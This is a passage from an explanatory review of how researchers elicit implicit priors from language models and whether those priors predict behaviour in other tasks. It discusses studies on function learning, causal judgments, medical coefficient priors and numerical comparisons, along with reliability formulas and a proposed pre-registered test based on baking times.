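The scoring may also have worked in the opposite direction here, favoring the squared exponential kernel. For Qwen 3 14B with four inputs, the reported totals average about −0.74 per prediction under the squared exponential and −0.88 under the Matérn ½. For comparison, a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 has a log density of −0.92 at its center. Fifty points cover very little of a four-dimensional space, so both kernels' predictions were probably close to what they would have been without examples.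 If the models answered with numbers near zero, like the outputs in their examples, the kernel with the slightly narrower predictive distribution would score higher regardless of the models' priors.

### Changing the inferred bias by training

Akata and colleagues then trained the models on functions from the kernel that fitted them worst, the squared exponential with a length scale of 8. They used supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce the correct output, and reinforcement learning, which gives a model's predictions a higher reward for smaller errors. Both methods changed only a small set of added weights, and both reduced the smallest model's errors on new functions.

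The table shows the average log-likelihood of the predictions under the training kernel, before training and after 2,000 steps.

| Model | Functions | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | Smooth | −6,390 | −3,830 | −3,990 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Rough | −5,030 | −5,980 | −3,780 |
| Qwen 3 14B | Smooth | −3,500 | −3,690 | −3,320 |
| Qwen 3 14B | Rough | −3,310 | −5,750 | −3,220 |

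Reinforcement learning raised the score in every row. Supervised fine-tuning lowered it on rough functions, which the researchers interpret as a sign that supervised fine-tuning memorizes training data while reinforcement learning generalizes. Supervised fine-tuning also slightly lowered the 14B model's score on smooth functions, the kind the model was trained on. The study lists that change as an increase of 190, but its before-and-after values show a decrease.

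A higher score under a smooth kernel doesn't have to mean that the model's prior has shifted toward smoother functions. If training halved every miss, a score of −6,390 under the smooth kernel would rise to about −1,600, while a score of −195 under a kernel with a length scale of 1 would rise to about −49. The smooth kernel's score would rise more because it started much lower. For the 8B model on smooth functions, supervised fine-tuning raised the score under a length scale of 1 from −195 to −28, so this kernel still fitted much better than the one used in training. The researchers originally identified the model's bias with its most likely kernel, and by that criterion the length scale hadn't changed.

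Training clearly changed the predictions and made many of them more accurate. Showing that it also changed the prior would require separating that change from the gain in accuracy, for example by comparing kernels after matching the overall size of the errors. Even then, the change in the prior might not carry over to other tasks.

### Number formatting and the order of examples

Some of the errors that make a model look rough could come from how numbers are written in the prompt. *LLM Processes* (Requeima, Bronskill and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Mixtral 8×7B, an open model, on three kinds of function. The model did best with one separator between input and output and another between examples, such as a comma and a new line. It did worse when the outputs covered a wider range or included negative numbers, perhaps because it had to write more digits and sometimes a minus sign.

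The functions in the Qwen 3 experiment were centered on zero, so about half of their outputs should have been negative. If minus signs and decimals cause extra mistakes, the uncorrected scoring will count those mistakes as evidence of a rough prior. Repeating the experiment with every output shifted above zero would test this, since adding a constant doesn't change a function's smoothness.

However, rescaling can remove information about what the numbers describe, which is why Requeima and colleagues kept the original values. For example, daily temperatures between 15 and 25 are harder to recognize as temperatures once they are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On weather data, their method had smaller errors than an earlier one that rescales its inputs, but the methods also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rescaling.

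The order of the examples had a large effect. Mixtral predicted better when the examples closest to the new input came last than when the examples were in random or sequential order. Order would not matter to a Bayesian who knows that the examples are independent measurements of one function. If a model's predictions depend on order, two orders of the same examples imply two different priors, and the researcher has to choose one or average them.

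Calculating a number's probability from token probabilities requires knowing where the number ends. Without an end marker, the probability of writing "1" and then "2" includes the probability of 12 but also of longer numbers, such as 120 and 1,250. Requeima and colleagues put a marker after every number in the prompt to distinguish between them.

Part of the slanted-line experiment may be similarly ambiguous. Watanabe and colleagues traced the probabilities of the digits 1 to 9 through the layers of Qwen2.5-VL 32B. In the middle layers, "1", the correct dot counting from the top, was briefly the most probable digit, before "5" replaced it in later layers. They conclude that the model computes the correct answer and then overwrites it. But if the model writes numbers one digit at a time, "1" could also be the first digit of 10 or 11.

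### People and models on the same extrapolation problems

Researchers don't seem to have run the iterated-learning experiment with functions on a language model. Cui and Yu's 2025 list of the subjects of earlier iterated-learning studies on language models doesn't include functions. The closest evidence comes from an old model. *Meta-in-context learning in large language models* (2023) reports that GPT-3 started with a bias toward positive, increasing functions, similar to people's, and adapted when the prompt included earlier tasks of the same kind. The Qwen 3 experiment can't show whether newer models share this bias, because its kernels differ in smoothness and treat rising and falling functions alike.

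Several studies give people and models the same or very similar extrapolation problems. In the slanted-line experiment, five models and 131 people received the same picture and wording. The line points at the top dot. On a scale where 0 is correct and 10 is the largest possible error, people averaged 4.15 and the models averaged between 4.91 and 7.78. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that the models share the human bias.

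This is hard to judge because the correct answer is the top dot, at the end of the column, so every mistake goes in the same direction. A respondent who always chose the middle dot would score exactly 5, and one who chose at random would average 5. Three of the five models scored between 4.9 and 5.2. Neither instructions to ignore prior knowledge nor 390 different preambles moved Qwen2.5-VL 32B's average far from the middle, but the same would be true of a model that chose the middle by default. The researchers recommend testing lines that point at a dot in the middle of the column.

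*Hyperphantasia* (2025), a benchmark of visual puzzles, includes puzzles about continuing straight and parabolic paths. At the medium level, people were right on 91% of the straight paths and 54% of the parabolas, while a preview version of Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% and 32%. Accuracy fell more for people, perhaps because they expected straight lines or just because parabolas are harder. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these explanations, but the wrong answers would help.

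Forecasting experiments come closer to measuring a prior. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave models a task that earlier researchers had designed for people. The respondent sees 40 values of a random series and predicts later ones. The series follows

x_t = μ + ρx_{t−1} + ε_t

where ρ is the persistence, or how much of one value carries over to the next, and ε_t is random noise. If μ is 0, the last value is 10 and ρ is 0.5, the best forecasts for the next two steps are 5 and 2.5. A respondent who thinks that ρ is 0.8 forecasts 8 and 6.4, so researchers can estimate the persistence that a respondent perceives from a series of forecasts.

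People tend to overestimate persistence, and so did the smaller models (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash). The larger models came close to the true value. The study didn't test current models, but if this pattern holds for them, greater accuracy would make them less like people on this task.

*What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2024) found that both people and ChatGPT extrapolated from past returns when forecasting stocks, and that ChatGPT relied even more on the most recent returns. Unlike people, ChatGPT extrapolated most strongly from recent gains.

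To compare priors over functions directly, researchers could give people and a current model the same examples in the same format and run the chain of learners with both. Measuring the slope and curvature of the final functions would show whether the model's chains also end in rising lines, without requiring a choice between kernels. Running one version with plots and another with numbers would show whether either prior depends on the format. Wilson and colleagues raised that possibility for people because the students in the original chains saw examples one at a time, while participants in their own study saw whole plots.

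## Whether an elicited prior predicts behavior in other tasks

Researchers usually elicit a prior to predict how a model will behave in other tasks. If a model answers a direct question as though pharaohs reigned for about 25 years, they want to know whether it will assume similar reigns when it drafts a timeline of a dynasty or checks a claim in an essay. To predict this, they need a measurement that stays fairly stable when the wording, role, answer format or readout changes. The model must also use the same expectations in both tasks, which even a perfectly stable measurement can't guarantee.

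### How unstable measurements weaken correlations

Suppose researchers measure the typical reign that each of many models expects, and then the average reign in timelines that the same models write. Errors in either measurement pull the correlation between them toward zero. Psychologists calculate the effect with the attenuation formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measurement 1 × reliability of measurement 2)

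Reliability is the share of variation in a measurement that comes from real differences between models. If two measurements have a true correlation of 0.8 and reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.7, their observed correlation should be about 0.47.

To find the reliability of an elicited prior, we can split each answer into parts:

answer = overall average + model + prompt + model-by-prompt interaction + sampling noise

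The model part is how far a model's answers lie above or below the average across all prompts. The prompt part is a shift that affects every model equally, such as when a wording adds five years to every estimate. The interaction is a shift specific to one model under one prompt, as when an expert role shortens one model's estimates and lengthens another's. Sampling noise is the variation between a model's repeated answers to the same prompt.

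If every model answers the same *k* prompts *n* times each, the reliability of its average answer is

V(model) / [V(model) + V(interaction)/k + V(noise)/(kn)]

where V stands for variance. The prompt variance drops out, because a shift that all models share leaves the differences between them unchanged.

In this hypothetical case, the model variance is 1, the interaction variance is 1.5, and there are enough samples for the noise to average out. The last column gives the highest correlation researchers could expect with an error-free second measurement.

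| Prompts per model | Reliability | Correlation ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Collecting more answers to a single prompt reduces only the noise, not the variance between prompts. Suppose single answers also have a noise variance of 5. A thousand answers to one prompt then give a reliability of 0.40, while one answer to each of ten prompts gives 0.61.

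*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, distinguishes test–retest reliability, the stability of scores when the same instrument is reused, from parallel-forms reliability, the consistency of scores across prompts with the same meaning. Scores could be almost identical on a retest with the same prompt even if a reworded prompt would rank the models quite differently. Lin describes an experiment by Oh and Demberg in which relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the moral preferences that other researchers had found in GPT models.

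Comparisons between studies are even less reliable. If each model answers a different prompt, the prompt variance no longer cancels out. With a prompt variance of 1.5, the reliability in the example falls from 0.40 to 0.25.

### Predictions for one model under one prompt

The ceiling applies to comparisons across models. A company that runs one model with one fixed prompt only needs to know what that model will do under that prompt. The interaction between model and prompt is part of what the company wants to predict, so more samples improve the estimate. An unstable prior can therefore still be useful to someone who never changes the setting.

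Reliability can also be low just because the models are alike. The six models that Cui and Yu tested converged on similar lifespan distributions, so even small prompt effects could change their ranking. Their lifespan priors would be poor for ranking the models but might still predict how each one answers.

The attenuation formula assumes that the errors in the two measurements are unrelated, but this assumption fails when both tasks share a prompt. If the same expert role precedes the direct question and the request for a timeline, it may shift both answers in the same direction. In the example, if each model responded to the prompt the same way in both tasks, the tasks could correlate perfectly even though 60% of the variance between models is specific to that prompt. Researchers might then conclude that the prior carries over between tasks, although a different role would change the models'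 ranking in both. A convincing test of transfer must therefore change the prompt as well as the task.

### GPT-4's causal judgments

Zhu and Griffiths tested whether the priors they had elicited from GPT-4 could predict its answers to further questions about genes and proteins. They kept the cover story but varied the number of DNA fragments in each group (8, 16 or 32, instead of always 16) and the number of those fragments with an active gene, from none to all. For every set of counts, they compared GPT-4's answer with the posterior means of three Bayesian models with different priors.

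One model had a uniform prior, which makes every combination of background strength w₀ and protein strength w₁ equally likely. Another had a "sparse and strong" prior from earlier research on people, which favors a single strong cause. For proteins that turn genes on, its formula is

p(w₀, w₁) ∝ exp[−5(w₀ + 1 − w₁)] + exp[−5(1 − w₀ + w₁)]

This density is about 74 times higher where one cause always works and the other never does than where both work half the time. The last model used the elicited prior, a smoothed version of GPT-4's answers from round 12 of the chains. The table shows root-mean-square deviations on a scale from 0 to 1.

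| Protein | Measure | Uniform prior | Sparse and strong prior | Elicited prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns genes on | Correlation | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Turns genes on | Deviation | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Turns genes off | Correlation | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Turns genes off | Deviation | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

Zhu and Griffiths conclude that they recovered GPT-4's implicit prior. The elicited prior beat the sparse and strong prior on every measure, but the uniform prior is the more important comparison because it can be used without running any chains. For proteins that turn genes on, the elicited prior improved on the uniform prior's correlation by only 0.01 and its deviation by 2 points out of 100. For proteins that turn genes off, it predicted the pattern of the answers better but missed their values by slightly more. The study gives no confidence intervals for these differences.

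This is also near transfer, meaning that the new task closely resembles the old one. The role, story, questions and answer format stayed the same, and the chains had also used one of the nine combinations of sample sizes. Any effect of these settings on GPT-4's answers would appear in both the prior and the new judgments. Even a model that merely copied observed proportions could do well on this test. Its chains would drift toward extreme values, and a prior that favors extreme values predicts answers close to the observed proportions.

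In most of the questions, the prior also had little effect on the expected answer. If 12 of 16 unexposed fragments have an active gene, a respondent judging from those fragments alone would expect 72 active genes in the next 100 with a uniform prior for the background strength, and 74 with a moderately U-shaped prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5). With 24 active genes in 32 fragments, the two answers differ by less than a point. Gaps this small are hard to detect when GPT-4's answers typically miss the predictions by about 20 points.

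The prior matters more where the evidence is ambiguous. If the gene is active in all 8 unexposed fragments and all 8 exposed ones, the protein may be powerful or useless. With uniform priors for both strengths, the posterior mean of the protein's strength is 55 out of 100. If the prior density for the protein's strength is instead proportional to the square of that strength (prior mean 75), the posterior mean is 77. Questions like this would distinguish the priors much better than an average over all possible counts.

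The scoring also makes the comparison harder, because in the theory behind iterated learning each GPT-4 answer is a random draw from the posterior, but the test compares those answers with posterior means. Single draws would differ from the mean even if the prior were exactly right. For example, after 8 active genes in 16 unexposed fragments, a uniform prior gives a posterior standard deviation of 0.11. A better score would measure how probable each of GPT-4's answers was under each posterior.

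Zhu and Griffiths did not run such a test for coins, because the prior has little effect on those estimates. They also did not run one for everyday quantities, such as lifespans and film earnings, where they note that predictions depend solely on the prior. Because of that dependence, these quantities would have provided a more demanding test than genes, especially in a task with a different format. Adding the prior measured in people as another baseline would have shown whether GPT-4's own prior predicts its behavior better than a human prior does.

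### Stated priors and learning from examples

A model can also state a prior about a prediction problem and then make the predictions itself. *AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2025) compared the stated priors with the predictions on medical data. For example, a doctor might predict urinary tract infections from how often a patient wakes at night and uses the bathroom. In a linear model, each of these features has a coefficient that sets how much it raises or lowers the prediction. The researchers asked language models for a mean and standard deviation for each coefficient. They combined the answers to 100 descriptions of each task, made by pairing ten rewordings of the system prompt with ten of the user prompt.

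To find out which coefficients GPT-3.5 Turbo used when it made predictions itself, the researchers told it to act as a linear model and gave it 25 random sets of feature values without any real examples. They fitted coefficients to its predictions and repeated this five times for each description. The fitted coefficients formed the "in-context prior", which they compared with the stated prior using an energy statistic that ranges from 0, when two distributions are identical, to 1.

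| Task | Energy statistic |
|---|---|
| Hypothyroidism | 0.15 |
| Heart disease | 0.18 |
| Breast cancer | 0.31 |
| Diabetes progression | 0.38 |
| Urinary tract infection | 0.39 |

Capstick and colleagues offer two explanations for the mismatch. Either the stated prior misrepresents the information stored in the model, or the model can't use that information when it makes predictions. They favor the second, because the in-context coefficients often clustered around zero, as if the features had little effect.

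Part of the mismatch may come from how the two priors are compared. Suppose a model's stated prior for a coefficient has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the model then uses a coefficient of exactly 1 in all its predictions. The stated prior would be broad and the in-context prior would be a single spike, even though the model's best guess was the same in both. Comparing the centers and spreads separately would show how much of the mismatch is a difference in spread. Such a difference would not explain why the in-context coefficients moved toward zero.

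The researchers also checked whether the model learned from examples as Bayes' rule requires. They gave it 25 real cases, extracted its new coefficients, and compared them with the posterior calculated from its in-context prior. The two agreed well for diabetes but not for heart disease, where even a correct prior would have poorly predicted what the model did after seeing the cases. For breast cancer and hypothyroidism, the model's predictions no longer resembled those of a linear model, so the comparison wasn't reliable.

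Yet the stated priors were useful when the researchers put them into an ordinary linear model and updated them with standard statistical software. In the dementia study, models with stated and uninformative priors reached the same peak accuracy at predicting infections, but the model with a stated prior got there 220 days earlier, with about 15 labeled cases. A prior can therefore contain accurate information about the world and still predict the language model's own behavior badly.

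The stated priors were averaged over 100 descriptions, so the wording of any one description probably doesn't explain the mismatch. But all 100 were rewordings of one original and may share its peculiarities. The comparison of stated and in-context priors also covers only GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already old when the study appeared.

### Numerical estimates and pairwise comparisons

A model's estimates of the lengths of two rivers imply an answer to which is longer. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) checked whether models' comparisons agree with their own estimates. They tested ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on ten quantities, including the heights of buildings, the populations of cities and the hotness of peppers. For each pair, they used three wordings to ask which item was larger and three to ask which was smaller, and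 they asked each question with the items in both orders.

The models' comparisons were less accurate than the ones their estimates implied. The smallest models did barely better than chance. For these models, a simple regression based on the order of the items, their popularity and their associations with words such as "longest" predicted their choices better than the models' own estimates. Order had the largest effect. In a balanced set of questions, Qwen3-1.7B was nearly twice as likely to be right when the correct item was in the position the model favored.

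Larger models followed their estimates more often, particularly when the two numbers were far apart or the estimates were accurate. Letting the Qwen3 models reason before answering raised both accuracy and agreement with their estimates by 5 to 9 percentage points, but many answers still contradicted the estimates.

One reason is that the estimates changed between tasks. When asked directly, Qwen3-32B put Mount Davis at 2,160 meters and Grand Colombier at 1,686. When it reasoned about which was lower, it gave heights of about 1,482 and 1,547 meters and correctly chose Mount Davis. A researcher who relied on the direct estimates would have predicted that it would choose Grand Colombier.

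Larger models' estimates of the same quantity varied less across three wordings of the question, and their comparisons agreed more often. Most models were more accurate when asked for the larger item than for the smaller one, but the difference was negligible for Qwen3-32B. Lehmann and colleagues also report that the three wordings produced three different answers in fewer than 1% of cases. This is weak evidence of stability, because three answers about two items can't all differ unless at least one is invalid.

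When scoring the estimates, the researchers kept the number closest to the truth if a response contained several, and out of three estimates they used the one in which the model was most confident. Both choices probably made the estimates look more accurate, and so widened the gap between estimates and comparisons.

These were estimates of known facts rather than priors, and the models gave their most probable answer instead of a random sample. The result still weakens the case that an elicited prior predicts behavior in other tasks. If a model's estimate of a river's length doesn't reliably determine how it compares that river with another, its prior over river lengths may not either. Any prediction would also have to account for order and popularity.

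### Priors in program induction

How a prior is elicited also matters when another program relies on it. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) describes an algorithm that uses language models to guess a hidden Python function from example inputs and outputs. Many functions fit any small set of examples, so the algorithm needs a prior over programs, which it estimates by sampling programs from the language model. It groups programs that behave alike on a fixed set of inputs, requests the hidden function's output at the most informative input, and discards programs that give a different output. It stops when one group has more than half of the remaining probability.

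Suppose the hidden function returns 4 when given 2. It might double the number, add two or square it, and a model might give these programs probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Because doubling has a majority, the algorithm would stop immediately and return it. A temperature of 2, applied to whole programs, would lower the probability of doubling to 0.47, so the algorithm would have to ask another question. Asking for the output at 3 would identify the function, because the three programs return 6, 5 and 9. In this invented example, changing only the temperature lets the algorithm find a squaring function.

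For all six models, the most probable group of programs contained the target much less often than the group's probability implied. Between 34% and 63% of runs ended with a wrong program. Chan and Cotterell report that the choice of prompt and temperature can reduce premature stopping, so some of these errors come from the elicitation settings.

When the algorithm draws new programs after several questions, the model may reason first and uses a tuned temperature. The algorithm then weights the programs by probabilities calculated without the reasoning or the temperature. These weights performed about as well as exact ones. With either kind of weight, the algorithm needed significantly fewer examples than when it treated all the sampled programs as equally likely, so the model's probabilities contained useful information. In most settings, the algorithm was also more accurate than a language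 model that chose its own questions, by up to 22 percentage points, but Ministral 8B did worse with the algorithm.

The experiment tests whether a model's prior fits the functions in a benchmark, not whether it predicts the model's behavior in other tasks. It shows that a prior can improve on a uniform one even if it is miscalibrated and sensitive to its setting.

### Stated values and choices

An analogous question is whether the values a model states predict the choices it recommends. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models and 47 people a standard questionnaire about ten values, such as security and tradition. They then asked what a person should do in realistic dilemmas whose options reflected different values. The correlation between stated values and those expressed in the choices was only 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people.

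Rewording changed the models' questionnaire scores by 9.3% on average and their choices by 2.5%, though the two percentages refer to different scales. The researchers averaged over five wordings, so sensitivity to wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But each correlation compares only ten values. For a single profile, a correlation of 0.32 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.39 to 0.79, and adding models barely narrows the interval when they all make nearly the same choices.

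A self-report can predict some behaviors better than others. Lin describes personality scores that correlated only weakly with users' perceptions of a model during task-based conversations, but were somewhat more closely related to readers' ratings of its creative stories. An elicited prior might likewise predict one kind of output but not another.

### The arguments for and against transfer

Critics can argue that a prior that depends on how it is elicited has no fixed value to apply to other tasks. Suppose a model expects pharaohs to reign for 23 years under one prompt and 31 under another. There is no obvious reason to expect either number to predict the timeline the model writes under a third prompt.

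Even a stable set of answers can fit many priors. For example, the model that copies the observed proportion of heads could have a flat prior or a sharply U-shaped one, and these predict different bets. After a single flip of heads, the next flip has a 67% chance of heads under the flat prior and is almost certain to be heads under the U-shaped one. Wording can cause a similar ambiguity when it changes how much the model trusts the evidence.

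Behavior also depends on what the model is trying to achieve. Given the earlier bell curve for lifespans, someone asked for a best guess would answer 75. Someone planning savings, who considered running out of money nine times as bad as having some left over, would plan for the 90th percentile, about 96. A researcher who knew only the prior could not tell which number to expect.

Defenders of elicited priors can reply that people's answers depend on context too. When Huang, Qin and colleagues repeated some dilemmas with the options reordered, people gave the same answer only 69% of the time. Psychologists can still use human priors to make predictions, as Griffiths and Tenenbaum did with students' estimates of a typical pharaoh's reign.

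This comparison is only partly reassuring, because psychologists usually average over many people, whose individual reactions to a question partly cancel out. A prompt affects all of one model's repeated answers in the same way, so only varying the prompt can average that effect out.

Dependence on context is less of a problem if it follows a rule. If an expert role shortened a model's estimates by a fixed proportion in every task, researchers could account for the role in their predictions. The comparisons of rivers and buildings showed some regularity, with large models following their estimates more closely when the numbers were far apart. Researchers would have to show that such a rule holds for prompts they did not use to find it, but Zhou and colleagues found that persona effects estimated under one set of prompts often transferred poorly to reworded ones.

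Averaging over settings is the simplest remedy, and it works well in the hypothetical case with ten prompts. But an average can hide a split between two opposite answers. The medical predictions also suggest that averaging over wordings can't remove a difference between a model's stated expectations and the ones it uses.

An elicited prior that is stable across prompts could still fail to predict a model's behavior on unfamiliar inputs. For example, a model might give the same distribution of human lifespans under a thousand different prompts. If someone then asks it to plan pensions for people taking a new drug that slows aging, it might use the same distribution, add ten years to every lifespan or make the distribution much wider. The elicited prior is compatible with all three. Further training could also change the model's predictions, as it did in the experiments on learning functions.

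### A test that would decide the question

A decisive test would elicit a prior under many settings and use it to predict behavior in a task that looks quite different. Baking times would suit this test because human priors for them are already available. Researchers could measure each model's prior in 40 settings by combining ten wordings, two roles and two readouts. They could compare the results from two halves of the settings to estimate reliability, then average over all 40.

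For the new task, researchers could tell the model that a cake has been in the oven for 20 minutes and ask it to write a schedule for the rest of the afternoon. The schedule would imply a total baking time without an explicit request for one. They could use several versions of this task, none sharing a role or wording with the elicitation prompts, so that the effects of shared prompt features aren't mistaken for transfer.

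Before collecting any schedules, the researchers would publish their predictions, along with the likelihood, the rule for turning a posterior into a planned time, and the scoring method. A cautious cook might plan to check a cake before it is likely to be done, so the rule should come from a separate set of practice tasks. Whoever extracts the times from the schedules should not know the predictions.

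Researchers should compare the predictions with those from several baselines. A uniform prior shows whether the elicited prior helps, and a human prior shows whether it adds anything to general knowledge of how people think about cakes. A prior elicited from another model would show whether the measurement captures anything specific to the model being tested. Real baking times would also be useful, since a model with accurate knowledge of them might match them regardless of the answers it gave during elicitation.

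The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Suppose researchers divide two hours into 24 five-minute intervals and record the probability that each prior's predictions give to the interval the model chose. A uniform distribution gives 0.042. If predictions from the human prior typically give 0.15 and those from the elicited prior 0.20, the elicited prior beats the uniform one by 1.57 in log probability. But the human prior beats the uniform one by 1.28, so the elicited prior improves on the human prior by only 0.29.

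The test should concentrate on cases where the baselines disagree. The reigns of pharaohs and causal questions with ambiguous evidence are good candidates, though most of the causal questions in the GPT-4 test had clear evidence. With enough models, researchers could also correlate the elicited priors with the behavior and correct for the unreliability of both measurements. If each had a reliability of 0.87, an observed correlation of 0.50 would correspond to a true one of about 0.57.

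If the elicited prior beat every baseline under new prompts, that would be good evidence that it describes expectations the model uses in more than one task. If it beat them only when both tasks shared a prompt, it would be useful for a fixed application but not as a general description of the model. A last set of questions could describe an unfamiliar oven that bakes in half the usual time, with predictions again published in advance. If the prior predicted answers about ordinary ovens but not this one, that would mean it predicts behavior only in familiar cases.
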